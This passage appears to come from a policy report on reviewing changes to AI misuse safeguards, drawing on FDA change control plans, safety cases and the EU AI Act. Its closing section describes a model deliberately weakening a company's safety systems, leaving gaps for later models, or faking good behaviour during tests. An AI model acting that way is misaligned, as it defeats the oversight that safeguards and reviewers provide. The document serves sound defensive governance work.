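| Existing filter | 4% | Not measured |
| Proposed filter | 5% | 3.5% |

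The company cannot use the 3.5 percent figure to show what the change does, because nobody has run the existing filter on the new test set. Raising the threshold can only let more requests through, so the existing filter must miss at most 3.5 percent on the new set, and the apparent improvement comes entirely from an easier test. If the existing filter misses 2.5 percent on the new set, the change adds one point, just as it did on the old set.

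The new set also changes what the limit means. If the existing filter misses 2.5 percent on it, the margin below 10 percent grows from 6 to 7.5 points and the team's allowance grows from 0.6 to 0.75 points, even though the filter has not improved. So the company would have to set the limit again for the new test.

The team may have done all this in good faith. Old tests do become outdated, and the log of blocked requests is a natural place to find recent dangerous ones. But a test built from that log will overstate the filter's performance, because it leaves out the requests the filter missed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats the statement that test requests represent real ones as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The company should do the same. It should first decide whether to adopt the new set, while no proposal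 depends on the answer. It can then run the existing filter on the set, update the baseline and the limit, and only then consider the higher threshold.

### Release, records and audit

If the reviewer approves the change, the company can release it to a small share of users first. Because users won't report the dangerous requests that get through, testers should send known dangerous requests through the live system at each stage of the release and count how many it misses. The company should also decide in advance how many misses would make it restore the old threshold.

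The record should include every test run, even those with unwelcome results, along with rejected alternatives and earlier versions of the proposal. Reviewers should write down their doubts even when they approve. Much of this can be automatic if the testing software saves its own results. An auditor can then pick changes at random, rerun the tests, and compare the latest figures with the first baseline. The company could publish the number of changes, who approved them, and how far the miss rate has moved, but not the full record, because details such as a filter's exact threshold would help attackers.

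### Approving changes in advance

A filter may need updating every day, and no reviewer could examine each update this closely. Medical device regulators have had a similar problem. Under US rules, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but makers of AI devices want to retrain them often. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance, and Congress authorised this in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

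The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, and whether software will make them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the device, test it and release the update. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
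- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, if it follows the protocol. Developers must not have access to the test data, and the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse a test set how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. The manufacturer tests the new version against both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against gradual decline. If the new version misses its targets, the manufacturer does not release that version and records the failure. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new authorisation.

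Fibresolve, a product that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on a locked test set, and its developers compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients.

The current edition of the guidance dates from August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan under this edition does not give blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, take on new uses, or have its model replaced without restriction.

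Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found one in only 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Public information on 72 percent of those 43 devices covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for telling users about changes. The researchers called the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify what caused it. Use may be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

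The same review criticises the plans' public summaries because none described continuous monitoring or specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have put these details in the confidential versions, but outsiders can't check. Neither study measured whether devices with plans were safer after their updates, which is what an AI developer would most want to know. The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which are closer to chatbots. It asked for comments in August 2026 (FDA (2026)) and, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, received more than 500, with competing advice.

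### Which safeguard changes would qualify

FDA plans may include only changes meant to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness. An AI developer would need a narrower rule, because the team in the biology example could truthfully call a filter more effective if it blocked fewer legitimate questions. To qualify, a change should not raise the miss rate on a locked test set.

| Change to a safeguard | Approve in advance? | Reason or condition |
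|---|---|---|
| Retraining a filter on newly discovered jailbreaks | Yes | Misses must not rise, and blocked legitimate requests must stay under a set limit |
| Extending a filter to another language | Yes | It must meet the same targets in that language and stay as good in the others |
| Undoing an emergency tightening | Yes | Only back to a setting that a reviewer has approved, once the emergency is over |
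| Raising a filter's threshold | No | More dangerous requests get through |
| Exempting a new group of users | No | The test results don't describe this group |
| Putting a new model behind the filter | No | The consequences of a miss may be different |
| Replacing the test set | No | The targets in the plan depend on it |

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A plan approved in advance would suit these updates well, since they are routine, their purpose is to block more attacks, and software can check the results within minutes. But the locked test set would become less reliable, because a team that sees its score every day gradually learns what the test contains, even if it never sees a question. The developer would have to replace the set periodically, with a separate review each time.

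### Keeping a safety case up to date

Reviewers can use a safety case to see which earlier conclusions a change has put in doubt. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer, arguing that misuse of a chatbot won't cause more than a certain amount of harm. Paid testers try to get around the safeguards and record how long it takes. A mathematical model then estimates how many people would give up before succeeding. In the biology example, the share of attempts that get through rises from 4 to 5 percent. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need an average of 20 attempts for each dangerous answer instead of 25. Reviewers can judge the danger better from the number of attempts than from the percentages, because they can ask whether the five extra attempts would have made anyone give up.

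Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to correct any problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access to the chatbot. Clymer and colleagues chose that period arbitrarily and then checked it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. They warn that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

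For change control, the weakest part of this safety case is its claim that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. Its evidence is the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seems likely to remove the safeguards. But the developer's staff are best able to weaken them and may have good reasons for wanting to. A record of properly reviewed changes would be better evidence than the developer's commitments.

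*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends linking each claim in a safety case to an analysis of how the system could cause harm, so that reviewers can find the claims they need to revise after a change. Suppose, for example, that the company bans users who repeatedly trigger the biology filter. A higher threshold will flag fewer requests, so fewer attackers will lose their accounts. The team proposing the change might not think of account bans, but a reviewer who followed the links from the filter would find them.

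*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that updates a system's safety case after each round of testing. Regulators or accredited outsiders would check the case, and a shared registry would preserve the approved versions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that developers need not recertify the whole system after every change. Minor changes might need only targeted tests, while a change to a robot's body or physical capabilities could require a new evaluation.

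These proposals partly answer a question that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left to future research: when and how developers should update a safety case after release. Developers must still judge which changes are minor. The reviewers of DeepMind's case suggest that each case state how long it remains valid and what model behaviour would invalidate it, which would be a useful safeguard against misjudging a change.

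### No settled baseline or trusted risk model

Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on well-defined systems and known ways of failing. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Clymer and colleagues call their risk estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A sceptic could fairly say that a tenth of the remaining margin is meaningless if the company made up the limit.

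The best reply is that change control depends mostly on comparisons, which need less knowledge than absolute estimates. A company can see that a misuse filter now lets through a quarter more dangerous requests without knowing the true risk from the filter. It can start with what it can measure and add other things as it learns about them.

The drawback is that staff will take most care over what the company measures, and a change could do harm elsewhere without affecting any of the figures. If the company was wrong to judge the original system safe, change control will preserve an unsafe system. Developers therefore still need to reconsider the whole safety case and the limit from time to time.

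### A new model behind the same filter

Suppose the biology filter misses 50 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model behind it gives useful help with 10 percent of those 50, so five requests succeed. The company then installs a better model that gives useful help with 40 percent and leaves the filter unchanged, so 20 succeed. A procedure that covers only changes to the filter would not trigger a review, even though four times as many dangerous requests succeed.

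To deal with this, the company can treat the model and its safeguards as one system, so that a new model requires new tests of every safeguard. The problem is harder for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the business can't freeze the system it assessed. The business could insist on a contract that guarantees a fixed version or advance warning of updates, and run a short set of tests every day to detect unannounced changes.

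Both remedies take money and time. A company that releases a new model every month would have to repeat its slowest tests each time, and a business that stays on a fixed version may miss security improvements. Putting an expiry date on each safety case takes less money and time, but the model's abilities may exceed what its safeguards can handle before that date. The DeepMind reviewers also observed that developers are deliberately building some of the abilities that could undermine a safety case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation.

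### Reviews that delay fixes

Attackers who find a way past a filter can keep using it while a fix is under review. Delay also makes changes pile up into large releases, in which faults are harder to trace. An AI developer should therefore make it easier to tighten a safeguard than to loosen one. An engineer on duty could lower the filter's blocking threshold at once and have the change reviewed afterwards, but would need approval before raising it.

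This is sensible, but it has three drawbacks. The first is that safeguards may only ever get stricter. After each incident the company quickly tightens them, and undoing the change takes a formal proposal that nobody has time to write. Biologists, security researchers and others with legitimate questions that sound dangerous would bear most of the burden. The company can reduce this burden by making emergency changes expire after, say, 30 days unless a reviewer renews them.

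Hasty protective changes can also do damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Even an emergency tightening of a safeguard should pass automated tests and go to a small group first, if only for an hour.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a safeguard. A filter retrained to catch more questions about viruses may catch fewer about toxins, even if its average performance improves. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will ensure that better performance in one area does not come with an unacceptable loss in another. An AI developer could count a change as tightening only if no important category gets worse, although some useful updates would then have to wait for full review.

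### No regulator with the power to refuse

The nuclear rule works partly because a plant operator whose change crosses the threshold has to ask the NRC for approval. An AI developer whose change crosses a threshold it set for itself asks one of its own employees or its board, and the chief executive may be able to overrule or replace a reviewer who says no. The company could also repeal the whole procedure.

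Some regulators do hold such powers over other AI products. The FDA can act against a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its authorised plan. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a system classed as high-risk legally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. The term covers changes of intended purpose and unplanned changes that affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of software that moves from supporting a decision to making it automatically. Like the FDA, the EU treats changes planned at the first assessment more leniently. These rules show that lawmakers can write an approval threshold for AI that changes often. But the Act's definition refers to an assessment that the provider carries out, so a new assessment does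 not necessarily require a regulator's permission.

Until a law requires more, a developer can make its reviewers harder to ignore. It could give an outside assessor the right to see every proposal above the threshold, and promise to publish any decision to overrule the assessor. It could also require public notice before it changes the procedure. A determined company could still weaken a safeguard, but it would have to do so openly, which may deter it when its reasons are poor.

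Outside review takes time, however. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. The reviewers had little contact with the company. No developer could wait three months to change a filter setting. Outsiders could examine the full safety case once or twice a year and review only the individual changes that cross the threshold. Even then, the company would have to show them test results and source material that it might prefer to keep secret.

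### When AI writes the proposal, the evidence and the review

An AI system could draft the case for a higher threshold, write the code that tests it, and summarise the results for a reviewer, who then asks a second AI system for advice. If both systems share a blind spot, the case, the summary and the advice may all support the change even though no one has independently checked it. AI reviewers are currently a weak defence because even the best often disagree with experts about safety proposals.

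This can go wrong even if the systems are honest. DeepMind's safety case relied on the idea that a model would need great skill at concealment to cause severe harm under normal supervision. The outside reviewers replied that one accepted change can be enough to cause such harm. They cite the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital, a trading firm that released faulty code on 1 August 2012, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. They also describe how a model could weaken a company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and leave gaps for a later model to exploit.

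A company can limit the damage by controlling where the evidence comes from. Whoever drafts the proposal, whether a person or an AI system, should not have access to the test set or the software that runs it. A person should read some of the raw material, such as the ten extra requests in the biology example, before reading any summary of it. If a safeguard restrains an AI model itself, the company could also bar that model from writing the tests.

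These steps use up some of the time that AI saves. The best model for finding flaws in a monitor may be the one that the monitor watches, and barring it from the work could leave flaws unfixed. Reading raw requests also requires experts, so a company that lets AI write more proposals has to hire more reviewers or limit how many proposals each team can submit.

Tests of a model also assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Clymer and colleagues defended that assumption in May 2025, partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer would have to check that this was still true for each new model. If that became doubtful, a low miss rate on a test would no longer be enough to approve a change to any safeguard that depends on the model's good behaviour.
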